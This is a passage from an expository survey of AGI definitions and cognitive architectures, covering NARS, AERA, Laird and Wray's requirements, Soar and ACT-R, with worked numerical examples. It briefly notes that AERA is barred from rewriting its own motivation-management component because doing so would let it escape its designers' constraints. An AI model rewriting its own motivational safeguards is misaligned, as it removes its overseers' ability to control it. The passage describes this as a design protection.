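Wang's own system is NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. It has a built-in grammar, rules of inference and routines for managing its memory, while its beliefs, goals and skills come mostly from experience. "Non-axiomatic" means that anything it has learned can be revised. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026) explains the logic starting from an ideal reasoner with a finite set of statements and enough time to derive everything that follows from them. For that reasoner, a statement is true if it is in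 the set or follows from it, and otherwise false. A real system gets its information piecemeal and never finishes deriving, so NARS replaces true and false with a degree of support from evidence.

It expresses this support in two numbers:

frequency = positive evidence / total evidence

confidence = total evidence / (total evidence + k)

Here k is a constant, which we can set to 1. Suppose the belief is that a certain train runs on time, and the evidence is that it did so on nine days out of ten. The frequency is 9/10, or 0.90, and the confidence is 10/11, or 0.91. The train is then late on the next two days. NARS revises the belief by adding the new cases to the old, which lowers the frequency to 9/12, or 0.75, and raises the confidence to 12/13, or 0.92.

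| Days on time | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 9 of 12 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.999 |

Confidence rose even after bad news because it measures how firmly the evidence fixes the frequency, not how likely the train is to be on time. After ten days, one more observation would have moved the frequency to between 9/11 and 10/11. The width of that range, 0.09, is the difference between 1 and the confidence of 0.91. With a larger k, NARS would consider more future observations and assign a lower confidence on the same evidence.

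A single probability would not distinguish nine days out of ten from 900 out of 1,000. Wang also denies that the frequency is a probability, since a system with too little time can't keep its beliefs consistent, as probability theory requires. The difference is clearest when NARS generalises. From "ravens are black" and "ravens are birds" it can infer "birds are black", with the same frequency as "ravens are black". *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024) calls this drastically different from anything in Bayesian or other statistical reasoning. Only the confidence reflects how weak the inference is. Ravens count as at most one piece of evidence about birds, so with k = 1 the confidence of the conclusion can't exceed 0.5.

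The same paper compares NARS with Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), a reasoning system that does use probabilities. When a system is very unsure how common things like ravens and birds are, the two methods often give similar results if you multiply each conclusion's strength (which NARS calls frequency) by its confidence. The dispute over whether these numbers are probabilities may therefore matter less in practice than in principle, at least for a system that knows little.

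### How NARS spends its time

NARS usually has far more questions and goals than it can pursue. It gives each a priority based on experience and divides its time accordingly. In each small step, it combines one of these tasks with a relevant belief. It rarely follows a line of reasoning to its end. It also forgets, because its memory is limited. If you ask it the same question twice, it may reason differently and give a different answer, since its beliefs and priorities have changed in between.

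This is puzzling because a computer can only run algorithms. Wang answers that each small step follows an algorithm but the sequence of steps does not. NARS puts the sequence together for one problem at one moment and may never repeat it. The designer therefore has to get the steps and the priorities right, and can't write a procedure for each kind of problem.

Wang claims that attention, forgetting and association all come from this one mechanism, and that learning and planning are aspects of the same process. NARS also reproduces several human biases, which Wang defends as unavoidable for anything that reasons with limited knowledge and time. Explaining so much with one mechanism is attractive, but it also makes the theory hard to test, because a supporter can attribute almost any wrong answer to a lack of experience or time.

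### The ladder of unfamiliar tasks

Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University has built a second research programme on Wang's condition. In *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, Thórisson (2020) calls Wang's definition "highly compact" and adds the qualification "discretionarily constrained" in the title. An earlier technical report by Thórisson's group drew partly on the definition and added a sequence of increasingly general learners, which Wang's paper lacks.

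*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) puts the machine learning of its time at level L0. An L0 system learns from a handful of inputs and outputs, usually for one task its designers specified. The paper illustrates the higher levels with jobs such as assembling furniture or moving books, computers and chairs from one office to another.

| Level | What the system can learn after it leaves the lab |
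|---|---|
| L1 | One complex task with features unknown in advance, in one situation |
| L2 | Several such tasks |
| L3 | Several such tasks, in other situations too |
| L4 | Such tasks in a wider range of environments and missions |

The ladder measures generality by how a system handles what its designers didn't know about, so a system like Deep Blue can't rank higher by being good at a task its makers prepared it for. The ladder is hard to apply because it relies on counting situations and tasks, and nobody has said where one situation ends and another begins, or how different two tasks must be to count as separate.

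To advance, a system needs cumulative learning, in which new knowledge adds to the old and makes further learning easier. Neural networks have often lost what they had learned before when they learned something new, a problem that Crosby and Shevlin (2020) describe in *Defining Artificial Intelligence* as "catastrophic forgetting".

### AERA

Nivel and colleagues argue that people can't write by hand all the knowledge such a system would need, so they want to supply a small "seed" of code and let the system build the rest. Their design is AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. The name means that the system produces its own components as it runs, acts from its own goals without direct outside control, and can inspect and rewrite much of itself.

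AERA stores what it learns in many small models, each linking a cause to an effect. For example, one model might encode the rule that if a robot's hand is at position p and moves by d, it will end up at p + d. When the hand is at 4 and starts to move by 6, the model predicts that it will reach 10. The same model also runs backwards. If the hand is at 4 and the goal is to have it at 10, the model produces the sub-goal of moving by 6. AERA receives feedback on how far the motor moved the hand, so if the movement was only 5, it can attribute the error to the motor and keep the model. Models that predict well run more often, and AERA eventually deletes those that keep failing.

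AERA plans by running its models backwards from goals and learns by creating models and weeding out poor ones, without a separate module for either. It must plan, learn and control its attention at the same time, because the world keeps changing while it reasons. AERA also records its own operations and treats these records as input, so it can learn how long its reasoning takes.

Like NARS, AERA relies heavily on scheduling small jobs. It runs the pieces of reasoning that seem most useful for its current goals and, when time is short, postpones or drops the others. When it has time to spare, it tries more speculative ones, some of which lead to better models that save time later. Nivel and colleagues call this loop recursive self-improvement. They call it bounded because resources are finite and because the system is not allowed to rewrite the part that manages its motivations, since doing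 so would let it escape its designers' constraints.

AERA is less open than Wang's ideal. Its designers accept specialised devices for jobs such as speech recognition and machine vision, arguing that a tailor-made solution is always more efficient for a well-defined job. Its programmers also supply its top-level goals and some initial models. In 2013 it could learn only linear mathematical relations and had to approximate others by applying linear ones repeatedly.

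The main experiment tested whether a prototype could learn to conduct interviews by watching people. The interviews were live and used more than one channel of communication. Nivel and colleagues report that the prototype, starting from its seed, learned the task through observation while running. This was an unusual task to attempt in 2013, because a system in conversation has to interpret the other person, plan its own contribution and keep to time simultaneously.

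Success at one complex task, however, reaches L1 at most on the group's own ladder. Even that depends on how much the seed contained, since the designers chose the task and could prepare for it. To demonstrate L2, the same system would have to learn a second, quite different task without new code, and L4 would require much more. *The Construction of Reality in an AI*, a 2023 review, also notes that the first version of AERA relied on learning by observation, which is only one way of learning.

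### Recent work

Wang's online overview, updated in February 2026, still lists AERA among the active AGI projects. According to the project's own description there, AERA shows cumulative learning of complex tasks in any domain and is the only system for achieving bounded recursive self-improvement. The interview experiment is not enough to support either claim.

Work on NARS in 2026 has dealt mainly with its logic and with making it easier to use. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* analyses a paradox in how the logic handles goals and proposes an extension to deal with it. *DriftScript* introduces a programming language for NARS agents, because the system's own notation, Narsese, is so hard to read and write that few non-specialists use it.

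*From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) tries to connect NARS to ordinary language. Its pipeline turns English reasoning problems into Narsese programs and runs them in ONA, a version of NARS meant for applications. The benchmark keeps only examples that ONA answers correctly, so every program in it works, which is useful for testing translators. But the benchmark is a poor measure of how well NARS reasons, because it excludes the problems ONA got wrong.

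### Weak systems and missing results

Wang's criterion sets no minimum level of performance. A newly installed NARS qualifies even though it can do almost nothing, and so would a reasoner whose adjustments always turned out badly. The openness requirement excludes the most trivial cases, such as a thermostat that learns when a family gets up but can't take on any other task. However, a very slow and forgetful system that accepted every task would still qualify.

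Wang replies that intelligence comes in degrees. One system is more intelligent than another if it can acquire knowledge in more forms, reorganise it in more complicated ways, or adapt more efficiently. But he thinks a fixed set of problems may not measure this. IQ tests work on people, he argues, because people start with similar inborn abilities, so whoever solves more problems must have learned better. That inference fails for a program specialised for IQ tests. But rejecting such tests leaves no way to measure degrees of intelligence. One remedy would be to give two systems the same unfamiliar experience and compare how much each learns from it.

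Crosby and Shevlin would give success at tasks a larger role than Wang's definition does, and they describe two kinds of intelligent system that the definition might leave out. A "Resilient Expert" knows so much, and has so many backup methods, that it rarely runs short of knowledge or time. Their example is the bee, which navigates by landmarks, the sun, polarised light and a record of its movements. A "Fragile Genius" is brilliant at one thing and helpless otherwise, such as a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but can't reliably eat or get dressed.

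The composer is a weaker example than the expert. Nobody has an algorithm for a great symphony, so composing is already work with insufficient knowledge. Wang could say that evolution did the adapting for the bee, and that a human expert was intelligent while acquiring the expertise. That would imply that people become less intelligent as they master their surroundings, unless they can still cope when those surroundings change. Wang would presumably accept this, since he applies the condition to a system's overall situation and not to every task, but most people don't talk about experts this way.

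Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, complains that Wang's definition is not exact, because a reader needs two and a half pages of explanation to learn what "insufficient knowledge and resources" means. Stone is right, and exactness is one of the four standards Wang sets for a definition, along with simplicity, fruitfulness and similarity to ordinary usage. But Stone also praises how well the definition fits the research on NARS, and for a design target that fit probably matters more than exactness.

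The shortage of results at scale is a more serious problem. Wang says that NARS doesn't compete with special-purpose methods, and that nobody should choose it for a job that already has an efficient solution. This is a fair reply to the complaint that NARS plays chess badly. But Wang also holds that intelligent systems normally have too little knowledge and time. If so, NARS should have the advantage on plenty of large tasks, and after some three decades its supporters can point to few.

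This counts against NARS more than against the criterion, since Wang allows that other designs might meet it. In 2020, Crosby and Shevlin thought that some researchers in deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks through rewards, were already pursuing much the same goal of lifelong, cumulative and open-ended learning. They thought that goal was a long way off.

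## Deriving requirements from the world the system must live in

Wang's definition starts from the single fact that a system never has enough knowledge or time. *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI* (Laird and Wray, 2010) starts from a fuller description of a system's situation. It lists eight characteristics of the environments, tasks and agents that matter for human-level intelligence, and derives from them twelve requirements that a design should meet.

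### From eight characteristics to twelve requirements

The requirements apply to a cognitive architecture, which *Cognitive architectures* (Langley, Laird and Rogers, 2009) defines as whatever stays constant in an agent over time and across tasks. It consists of the agent's memories, the form in which their contents are stored, and the processes that use and change those contents. The paper compares the architecture to a building's permanent foundation, roof and rooms, and the agent's knowledge, which can change, to the furniture.

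By 2010 there were many cognitive architectures and no good way to compare them. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) attributes this to the lack of a general theory of cognition, which left each architecture with its own premises. Laird and Wray thought researchers might get further by stating what they believed the world demands of an agent than by comparing designs feature by feature. The psychologist and AI pioneer Allen Newell had done something similar in two overlapping lists of 13 criteria that the human cognitive architecture would have to satisfy, which Anderson and Lebiere describe in *The Newell Test for a theory of cognition* (2003).

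The lists below follow the slightly modified version in Adams and colleagues' 2012 roadmap.

| | The world and the agent's place in it |
|---|---|
| C1 | The environment is complex, with diverse, interacting, richly structured objects |
| C2 | The environment is dynamic and open |
| C3 | Patterns that matter for the task occur on several time scales |
| C4 | Other agents affect how well the agent does |
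| C5 | The agent may face complicated, varied and novel tasks |
| C6 | The agent can perceive and affect its world only in limited, though complex, ways |
| C7 | The agent's computing resources are limited |
| C8 | The agent exists continually and for a long time |

| | What the architecture must do |
|---|---|
| R0 | Take on new tasks without reprogramming |
| R1 | Realise a symbol system |
| R2 | Represent and use knowledge tied to a particular sense |
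| R3 | The same for large bodies of diverse knowledge |
| R4 | The same for knowledge with different levels of generality |
| R5 | The same for diverse levels of knowledge |
| R6 | The same for beliefs that don't depend on current perception |
| R7 | The same for rich, hierarchical knowledge about controlling behaviour |
| R8 | The same for knowledge about its own thinking |
| R9 | Support anything from brief to unlimited deliberation |
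| R10 | Support diverse, comprehensive learning |
| R11 | Support incremental, online learning |

Legg and Hutter asked how an agent would do in every computable environment. Laird and Wray want human-level behaviour in environments similar to the real world, and this narrower aim lets them say something about the design. Legg and Hutter kept the limit on resources in C7 out of their definition, while Wang made it central to his.

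### Three derivations

Much of the reasoning can be reconstructed from the two lists. The simplest case is R0. Tasks can be novel (C5), so designers can't write a procedure for each one in advance. If the agent can't handle a new task with what it has, somebody must rewrite it. Since the agent exists for a long time (C8) in a world that keeps producing new things (C2), that rewriting would continue indefinitely. The agent must therefore be able to learn or be told anything specific to one task, and the machinery that learns it must serve every task.

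R6, which requires beliefs that don't depend on current perception, follows from limited interaction (C6). A household robot sees only a small part of the house at any moment, but objects elsewhere keep affecting each other (C1). If it sees a pan on a lit stove and then turns to the sink, it must keep believing that the stove is lit. It therefore needs a store of beliefs separate from what its cameras show. It must also be able to revise those beliefs, because somebody may turn the stove off while the robot is looking elsewhere (C2). Deep Blue didn't need any of this because the whole chessboard was always in view.

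R11, which requires learning to be incremental and online, takes more steps to derive. An agent that exists for years in a changing world can't rely on what it learned at the start, so it must keep learning. It could store everything that happens and retrain itself from scratch every night. But each night it would have to go through every day so far, and by the thousandth night it would have processed 500,500 days' worth of experience in total. An agent that learned from each day once would have processed 1,000. With limited computing resources (C7), the second agent can keep going long after the first has fallen behind, so learning should be incremental. It should also be online, meaning that the agent learns while it acts, because the world may change before the next nightly retraining.

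This last derivation has a loophole because C7 limits only the agent's own resources, and a developer with a large data centre might do the retraining instead. The argument therefore works best for an agent that has to look after itself.

### What the Knoxville workshop changed

In October 2009, researchers met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to draw up a roadmap to human-level AGI. The resulting paper, by Adams and colleagues, started from Laird and Wray's lists and made three changes. Objects now had to have internal structure (C1), so that simple labels would not be enough to represent them. The environment had to be open (C2), so that the agent couldn't rely on a fixed library of objects, relations and events. The third and most important change loosened R0, which had required a fixed structure for all tasks, to let the agent alter that structure.

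The derivation of R0 supports the new, looser version better than the original. It shows that the agent must handle new tasks without programmers stepping in for each one, but it gives no reason why the agent should keep the same structure throughout its life. Children's brains don't, since they form and lose connections as the child develops. A defender of the original could answer that the structure is fixed at a more abstract level, as a computer's design stays the same while its memory fills up. The difference matters for a system like AERA, which rewrites much of itself and so satisfies the looser version more easily than the original. But if the looser version lets an agent change any part of itself, it is no longer clear which part is the architecture.

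### Unknown games, picture books and coffee

Laird and Wray had asked for tasks in which all the characteristics are present at once, so that a system can't avoid any of the requirements. In response, the workshop proposed seven scenarios, each combining a set of tasks with an environment.

In one scenario, a system has to learn a wide range of video games, including some its developers have never seen. It gets only the picture and sound, and acts only through the controller. The game's score serves as pleasure or pain. The testers record how long it takes to learn and how well it plays. Another scenario puts the system through the reading curriculum of a primary school. Even the early picture books are difficult, because much of the story is in the pictures. Older pupils also have to judge a text, for instance what its author was trying to do and whether it is fair.

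The best-known scenario comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In the workshop's version, the robot knocks, explains itself to a householder who has no connection with its makers, finds the kitchen and everything it needs, makes coffee to the householder's taste, and serves it in another room. It may ask questions but may not have physical help. Nobody defines the problem for it in advance, so it has to discover the difficulties before it can solve them. Adams and colleagues thought that a ten-year-old could pass in most homes after a week of demonstrations and practice, and that the test would be extremely hard to cheat.

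The characteristics are useful for finding gaps in such tests. Adams and colleagues note that in the reading scenario the environment is not directly dynamic (C2), the tasks are in a sense fixed (C5), and other agents matter (C4) only if there are group exercises. The coffee test covers complexity and openness very well, but it ends after one visit, so it reveals little about how an agent would handle continual existence (C8). A fully trained robot could pass and remember nothing about the house the next day.

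Any long list of test tasks also invites what Adams and colleagues call the "big switch statement", in which a simple program recognises the task and hands it to one of many specialised programs. They don't want to encourage this design, though they don't rule out that human intelligence works somewhat like it. They recommend fairly broad families of tasks in environments that are not fixed beforehand, such as any preschool rather than a particular one. They add that many of the abilities on their list involve learning, so even the specialised programs would have to learn a good deal.

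### Starting from the learner

Eight years before Laird and Wray, Peter Voss drew up a list of requirements by a different method. In his 2002 chapter, published by the Kurzweil Library, he asks what a system needs to be able to learn anything. He answers that it needs senses, a coherent way to store the data they provide, and adaptable means of acting. It must also keep its knowledge up to date, handle noisy data, and recognise patterns that unfold over time.

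Voss derives one further requirement from the world, much as Laird and Wray do. Reality contains far more detail than any system can process, so the system must control where it looks and how closely. AI developers usually avoid this problem by selecting and formatting the data themselves. Voss objects that some of the intelligence is then in the developers rather than the software.

Both lists require a system to take on new tasks without changes to its program. They differ most over symbols. Voss wants the system to form concepts from its own perceptions, and says that systems with hand-coded concepts fail a fundamental test of intelligence. Voss's project therefore began with roughly animal-level abilities and left language and formal logic for later. Laird and Wray put a symbol system near the top of their list, and none of their twelve requirements is specifically about acting on the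 world.

### Starting from one job

Voss also remarks that Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if its designers had also built it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose patients. In *Requirements for General Intelligence*, Bieger and Thórisson (2018) used air traffic control as a source of requirements. They complain that most earlier lists came from researchers' intuitions, and they wanted to analyse a real job instead. They argue that people do this job and an AGI could in principle learn anything a person can, so an AGI must meet any requirement the job places on a machine.

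They concentrated on arrival control, which means keeping incoming aircraft moving efficiently and a safe distance apart. Rules can change from one day to the next, so the system must adapt almost immediately when a controller tells it about a new minimum distance. The number of aircraft in range also varies, which rules out a system that expects a fixed set of inputs. Nobody would hand the whole job to a machine at once, so the system must take it over task by task while working beside a person.

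Bieger and Thórisson arrive at 19 requirements in four groups. The system must learn in several ways, including from rewards and from teaching. Its learning must be cumulative. It must be flexible, which includes managing its time and calling a human when necessary. Finally, people must be able to understand how it reaches its decisions.

This last group doesn't follow from their argument. By their own account, people trust human controllers because of certification, regular evaluation, limits on working hours, and colleagues who can spot odd behaviour. Nobody can read a controller's reasoning line by line or switch off one of the controller's skills. Such features are sensible requirements for a machine on which lives depend, but people have general intelligence without them, so they can't be necessary for it.

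### Checking a design before it runs

Most tests need a running system, but Bieger and Thórisson wanted requirements that someone can check against a design by looking for the components each requirement calls for. A team can then choose between designs before spending years building one. Bieger and Thórisson also point out that developers are tempted to build something specialised for a published test, and that a list of tasks gives little guidance on what a design should contain.

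They applied their requirements to eight approaches. They concluded that deep neural networks fail virtually all the requirements, because nobody can tell what such a network bases its decisions on, there is no way to adapt just one part of it, and it forgets one task when it learns the next. Reinforcement learning learns as it goes, but ends up with a single opaque policy. Dividing the job into a hierarchy of smaller tasks makes that policy easier to follow, though usually a person has to supply the hierarchy. Decision trees, which classify a case by asking a series of questions, are easy to understand but don't carry much over from one branch to another.

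NARS and AERA were the two clear winners. Bieger and Thórisson believed NARS met every requirement or could be adapted to do so, but a graduate student would need about a year, with expert help, to learn it well enough to build a version for the project. AERA had similar problems and worse documentation.

It is hard to give this result much weight. Neither system had to land any aircraft, Thórisson helped design AERA, and the requirements are close to the aims that AERA and NARS were built around.

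The verdict on neural networks also shows a limit of judging systems by their design. Bieger and Thórisson thought it impossible for a neural network to learn online from a single example, because it must go through large data sets many times. That fairly describes how training changes a network's weights. But a language model, which is also a neural network, can pick up a task from a few examples even when its weights are frozen. This ability came from training, not from a separate component, so someone checking the design for the right parts could easily have missed it.

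### Are the requirements necessary?

Laird and Wray hypothesize that their requirements are necessary for human-level intelligence. Early in their paper, Adams and colleagues call the eight characteristics necessary for excluding narrow systems, but by the end they think Laird and Wray's criteria are most likely neither necessary nor sufficient.

The derivations show only that the requirements are necessary for an agent in the world that C1 to C8 describe. The exhaustive searcher has unlimited time, which violates C7, so it has no need to ration its deliberation. The restriction to that world matters little if the aim is to build something for the real world.

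People with severe amnesia are a more awkward case, because some of them can form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events, yet can hold a conversation and reason about an unfamiliar problem. They fall well short of R11, but few people would say that they lack general intelligence. Laird and Wray could reply, correctly, that such people need a great deal of help to live an ordinary life. But that makes R11 necessary for coping alone over many years, which is different from being intelligent at a given moment. Langley and colleagues similarly distinguish the few abilities an architecture strictly requires, such as recognition and decision making, from the whole set, which seems necessary to cover the full human range.

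### The symbol system

R1, the requirement for a symbol system, seems potentially circular. A symbol system uses rules to combine and manipulate tokens that stand for things. Laird helped to create Soar, an architecture that for many years kept all its long-term knowledge as explicit rules, so a requirement for symbols would favour his own approach.

The world's characteristics give a reason for R1. In a world of structured objects and novel tasks, the agent will encounter combinations it has never met. It has to tell a cup on a book from a book on a cup, and understand a cup on a piano the first time it sees one. It can't store every combination in advance, so it needs parts it can combine in new ways.

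That argument supports only the need for combinable representations. Symbolic and neural-network researchers have long disagreed about whether the parts must be explicit symbols with explicit rules, and nothing in C1 to C8 settles the question. A network might combine patterns of numbers instead. The word "realise" may be meant to allow this. If so, any system that handles combinations well enough would satisfy R1, whatever is inside it, which makes R1 plausible but of little use to a designer. If R1 means that designers must build in symbols and rules, it gives them useful guidance, but the derivation doesn't support it.

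### Are they enough, and can a system grow into them?

Laird and Wray say they don't expect their list to be sufficient. *Towards a cognitive architecture to enable natural language interaction in co-constructive task* (2025), a robotics paper that still uses the twelve requirements, notes that they mainly concern how a system represents and acquires knowledge. One gap is visible from the lists alone, because other agents affect performance (C4) but no requirement mentions understanding them. Adams and colleagues include this ability in their 14 areas of competence and illustrate it with a classic puzzle. Ben puts a ball in a red box while Sam watches, then moves it to a blue box while Sam is away. The system has to say where Sam will think the ball is.

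More recent lists are longer. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) includes social intelligence and adds a body, emotion, and the ability to form one's own goals. Laird and Wray have since written requirements papers with Steven Jones on more specific problems. Soar's *Publications* page lists one from 2025 on responding to unfamiliar events outside an agent's design scope, and another from 2026 on resolving conflicts between constraints.

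A longer list of requirements isn't necessarily closer to being sufficient, because some items are too vague to check. R10, "diverse, comprehensive learning", comes close to restating the goal, and anyone who could show that a system met it would hardly need to check the other eleven. R6 and R11 are much easier to test.

Even if the list of requirements were perfect, an architecture that met some of them might not be extendable to the others without failing the ones it already met, as Laird and Wray themselves point out. For example, a system may respond quickly (R9) when it has little knowledge but slow down as its knowledge grows (R3), because searching takes longer. A network that learns online (R11) may overwrite what it learned earlier. Some extensions are possible, since Soar's developers later added separate memories for facts and for past events. But Thorisson and Helgason (2012),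 in *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*, observe that Soar, like most AI architectures, had mostly ignored perception and action throughout its long history.

The workshop left this problem to individual projects, but it affects how to read the roadmap's measure of progress. Adams and colleagues suggest that a system's makers could claim very substantial progress if it did well, in several scenarios, on tasks covering half of the roadmap's areas of competence, and could say they were almost there at 90%. That is reasonable if the system can acquire the remaining abilities without losing the ones it has, but if its design makes the last tenth impossible, its makers may have to start again.

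## Soar and ACT-R: one fixed architecture for every task

John Laird had been working on a single architecture, Soar, for nearly thirty years when he and Wray drew up their requirements in 2010. The idea behind Soar goes back further, to a program of the late 1950s and to what Allen Newell, who co-wrote that program, came to think it lacked.

### From one method to one architecture

Newell and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver with the programmer Cliff Shaw. It kept the method for solving problems separate from the facts about any particular problem. The method, means-ends analysis, compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for an action that reduces differences of that sort. If the action isn't possible yet, making it possible becomes a new goal. Suppose you want to get a parcel to a friend in another city. The difference is distance. Posting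 the parcel reduces the distance but requires a stamp, so the next goal is to get a stamp.

The program proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles with this one method. But a person had to do a large part of the thinking first, by describing each problem in a suitable form, listing the legal moves, and supplying a table of which moves reduced which differences. The method also could not improve with practice.

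Newell later argued that psychology had a similar weakness. Researchers had separate theories of how people memorise lists, read and play chess, although the same mind does all three. *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990) called for a single system whose mechanisms would account for all these abilities. This is a demanding standard, because a mechanism added to explain list learning must not interfere when the system plays chess. For an engineer, the same idea means that generality should come from one fixed set of mechanisms, with only the knowledge differing from task to task.

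Newell put forward Soar as a candidate. He, Laird and Paul Rosenbloom had begun it in the early 1980s, and it served two purposes from the start. *A primary analysis of the Soar architecture* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 1991) assessed it as a basis for general intelligence, and *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition* (Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom, 1996) presented it as a theory of how people think.

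### How Soar makes a decision

*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes the current version of Soar. Working memory holds what the agent perceives, wants and has worked out so far, in small pieces such as "block A is on the table". The agent's skills are if-then rules that test and change the contents of working memory.

When several rules match the situation, Soar fires them all together, whereas many rule-based programs pick one. Soar chooses between operators, which are things the agent could do, such as moving a block, adding two numbers or looking something up in memory. Some rules propose operators, others compare the proposals, and others carry out the operator that Soar selects. A programmer can therefore add a reason for preferring one operator without changing the rules that carry it out.

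Each decision in Soar follows the same cycle. New information arrives from the senses and from memory. Rules then draw conclusions, propose operators and record preferences, for example that one operator is better than another or that a third is unacceptable. When no more rules fire, a fixed procedure uses the preferences to select an operator. The rules for that operator then change working memory or send a command to the motors, and the cycle begins again. A proposal lasts only while the conditions that produced it hold. For example, if a rule proposes that a robot drive forward while its path is clear, the proposal disappears when somebody steps in the way.

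Soar reaches an impasse when its rules don't determine what to do next. Soar's manual lists three cases: no rule proposes an operator, the preferences don't decide between several operators, or Soar has selected an operator but lacks the knowledge to carry it out. Soar then opens a substate, a separate workspace for finding the missing knowledge, whereas an ordinary program might stop or choose at random.

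The substate runs on the same cycle of proposing, choosing and applying operators. In it, the agent can imagine the results of an action, search its memory or ask a person. It can also reach another impasse and open a substate below the first. Soar uses substates both to plan, without a separate planning module, and to break up large jobs. If a robot selects "fetch the stapler" and has no rule that carries this out directly, the impasse leads it to select smaller operators, such as finding the stapler and going to it.

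A Soar agent keeps responding to changes in its surroundings while it deliberates. Suppose it is deciding which of several blocks to move and someone takes away all but one. Soar retracts the proposals to move the missing blocks. Because only one option remains, it also drops the substate it was using to decide, along with everything in it.

### The same puzzle before and after learning

Three blocks, A, B and C, stand on a table, and the agent has to build a tower with A on B and B on C. It can move one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top. The agent knows which moves are legal and what each one does. It also has a rule that favours any move that completes the tower, but no rule about where to start.

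There are six legal first moves, because each block can go onto either of the others. Nothing in the agent's knowledge favours one of them, so it reaches an impasse. In the substate it simulates the moves in turn and checks whether each would leave the tower one move from completion. If A goes onto B first, B is stuck underneath and can't go onto C. If B goes onto C first, A can then go onto B to finish the tower. The substate therefore returns B onto C as the best move, and the agent makes it. Its existing rule then selects the second move.

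At the moment the substate returns its result, Soar learns from it through a process called chunking. It traces back through the rules that produced the result and finds out which facts they tested. Some of those facts, such as the imagined position of B, existed only in the substate, so Soar traces these back further until it reaches facts that were there before the impasse. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. In this case the rule would be roughly as follows:

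If the goal is to have *x* on *y* and *y* on *z*, nothing is on top of any of the three, and moving *y* onto *z* is a possible move, then that move is best.

When the agent then has to build a tower from three different blocks, the same six proposals appear, but the new rule also fires and marks one as best. Soar selects it in a single decision, with no impasse and no imagined moves. The rule works for the new blocks because it contains variables instead of block names, and it ignores their colours because the original reasoning never used them.

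Chunking thus stores the result of slow reasoning as a rule that the agent can apply quickly. Laird says that a new implementation makes the learned rules correct relative to the reasoning in the substate, but that reasoning can itself be wrong. If the agent had been wrong about what a move does, it would have stored the mistake as a rule and stopped thinking about it. Soar doesn't chunk decisions that it made using numerical preferences, because chance might make them come out differently the next time.

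When a substate uses only the agent's own knowledge, as in the tower example, chunking just speeds up what the agent could already work out. But a substate can also use a guess, a remembered example or a person's advice, and the resulting rule then contains something new. Huffman and Laird (1995) relied on this in *Flexibly Instructable Agents* to build an agent that learned procedures from instructions.

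### More memories and another way to learn

For years chunking was Soar's only way of learning. Keeping all long-term knowledge as rules was elegant, but rules store facts poorly because they work in only one direction. A rule that produces the colour of an apple when you mention apples won't produce apples when you mention the colour. Keeping all the facts in working memory wouldn't help, because matching rules becomes much slower as working memory grows.

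Laird's group therefore added a semantic memory for facts. The agent describes part of what it is looking for, such as a room with a rubbish bin, and Soar retrieves the best match. When several facts match, Soar favours those it has used often or recently and those connected with the contents of working memory. If an agent in a canoe comes across the word "bank", it is more likely to retrieve the side of a river than a place to keep money.

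An episodic memory records the agent's experience by automatically storing a snapshot of the main state at the end of each decision. To save space, it records only what has changed. A robot can use this memory to recall where it last saw a stapler, then step forwards or backwards through what happened around that time.

The third addition was reinforcement learning. Some rules now attach to an operator a numerical estimate of the reward that will follow. If the estimate for turning left is 0.4, the value calculated from experience is 0.8 and the learning rate is one half, the estimate rises to 0.6. Soar uses these estimates only when its other preferences leave the choice open, so a programmer can forbid collisions from the start and let a robot learn the rest by trial and error.

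These additions count against the hope that a very small set of mechanisms would be enough. They are consistent with Newell's main idea, because none of them is built for a particular task, as a chess module would be. But the fact that the architecture is fixed explains less each time designers have to extend it. Laird still assumes that creativity and analogy will come from knowledge, without special machinery, but is much less sure that common sense will. Soar also has no automatic way to learn facts for its semantic memory, so the agent has to store them deliberately.

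### ACT-R and the strength of a memory

Like Soar, ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, has rules, a working memory and a long-term memory for facts. In *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), Laird traces many of the differences between the two to their aims. Soar is mainly for building capable agents and ACT-R is mainly for modelling human behaviour, though people have used each for the other purpose.

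Working memory in ACT-R is a small, fixed set of buffers. One holds the current goal, another holds what the agent has just retrieved from memory, and others connect to sight and movement. Each can hold only one "chunk", which in ACT-R means a small bundle of facts, such as 3 + 4 = 7, not a learned rule. Rules can test only what is in the buffers. Only one rule fires at a time, and each firing represents about 50 milliseconds of human thought. If several rules match, ACT-R tends to choose the one with the highest utility, a number it learns from reward.

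To answer "what is 3 + 4?", ACT-R might use one rule to request the relevant fact from memory and a second to read the answer from the retrieval buffer. With practice, it combines the two into a rule that gives the answer directly. This process is the counterpart of Soar's chunking, but it joins pairs of successive rules, while chunking can compress a whole substate.

ACT-R is best known for its treatment of memory. Each chunk has an activation, which determines how likely the agent is to retrieve it and how long this takes. The part of the activation that depends on past use is

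B = ln(Σ t^(−d))

Here t is the time since one past use, the sum covers all past uses, and d is the decay rate, which modellers usually set to 0.5. If the agent used a fact 4 seconds ago and 16 seconds ago, the two terms are 1/√4 = 0.5 and 1/√16 = 0.25. They add up to 0.75, so B is ln(0.75), or about −0.29. The table shows B for that fact over the next minute.

| Past uses, in seconds ago | Sum | B |
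|---|---|---|
| 4 and 16 | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| 64 and 76 (a minute later) | 0.24 | −1.43 |
| 1, 64 and 76 (after one more use) | 1.24 | 0.21 |

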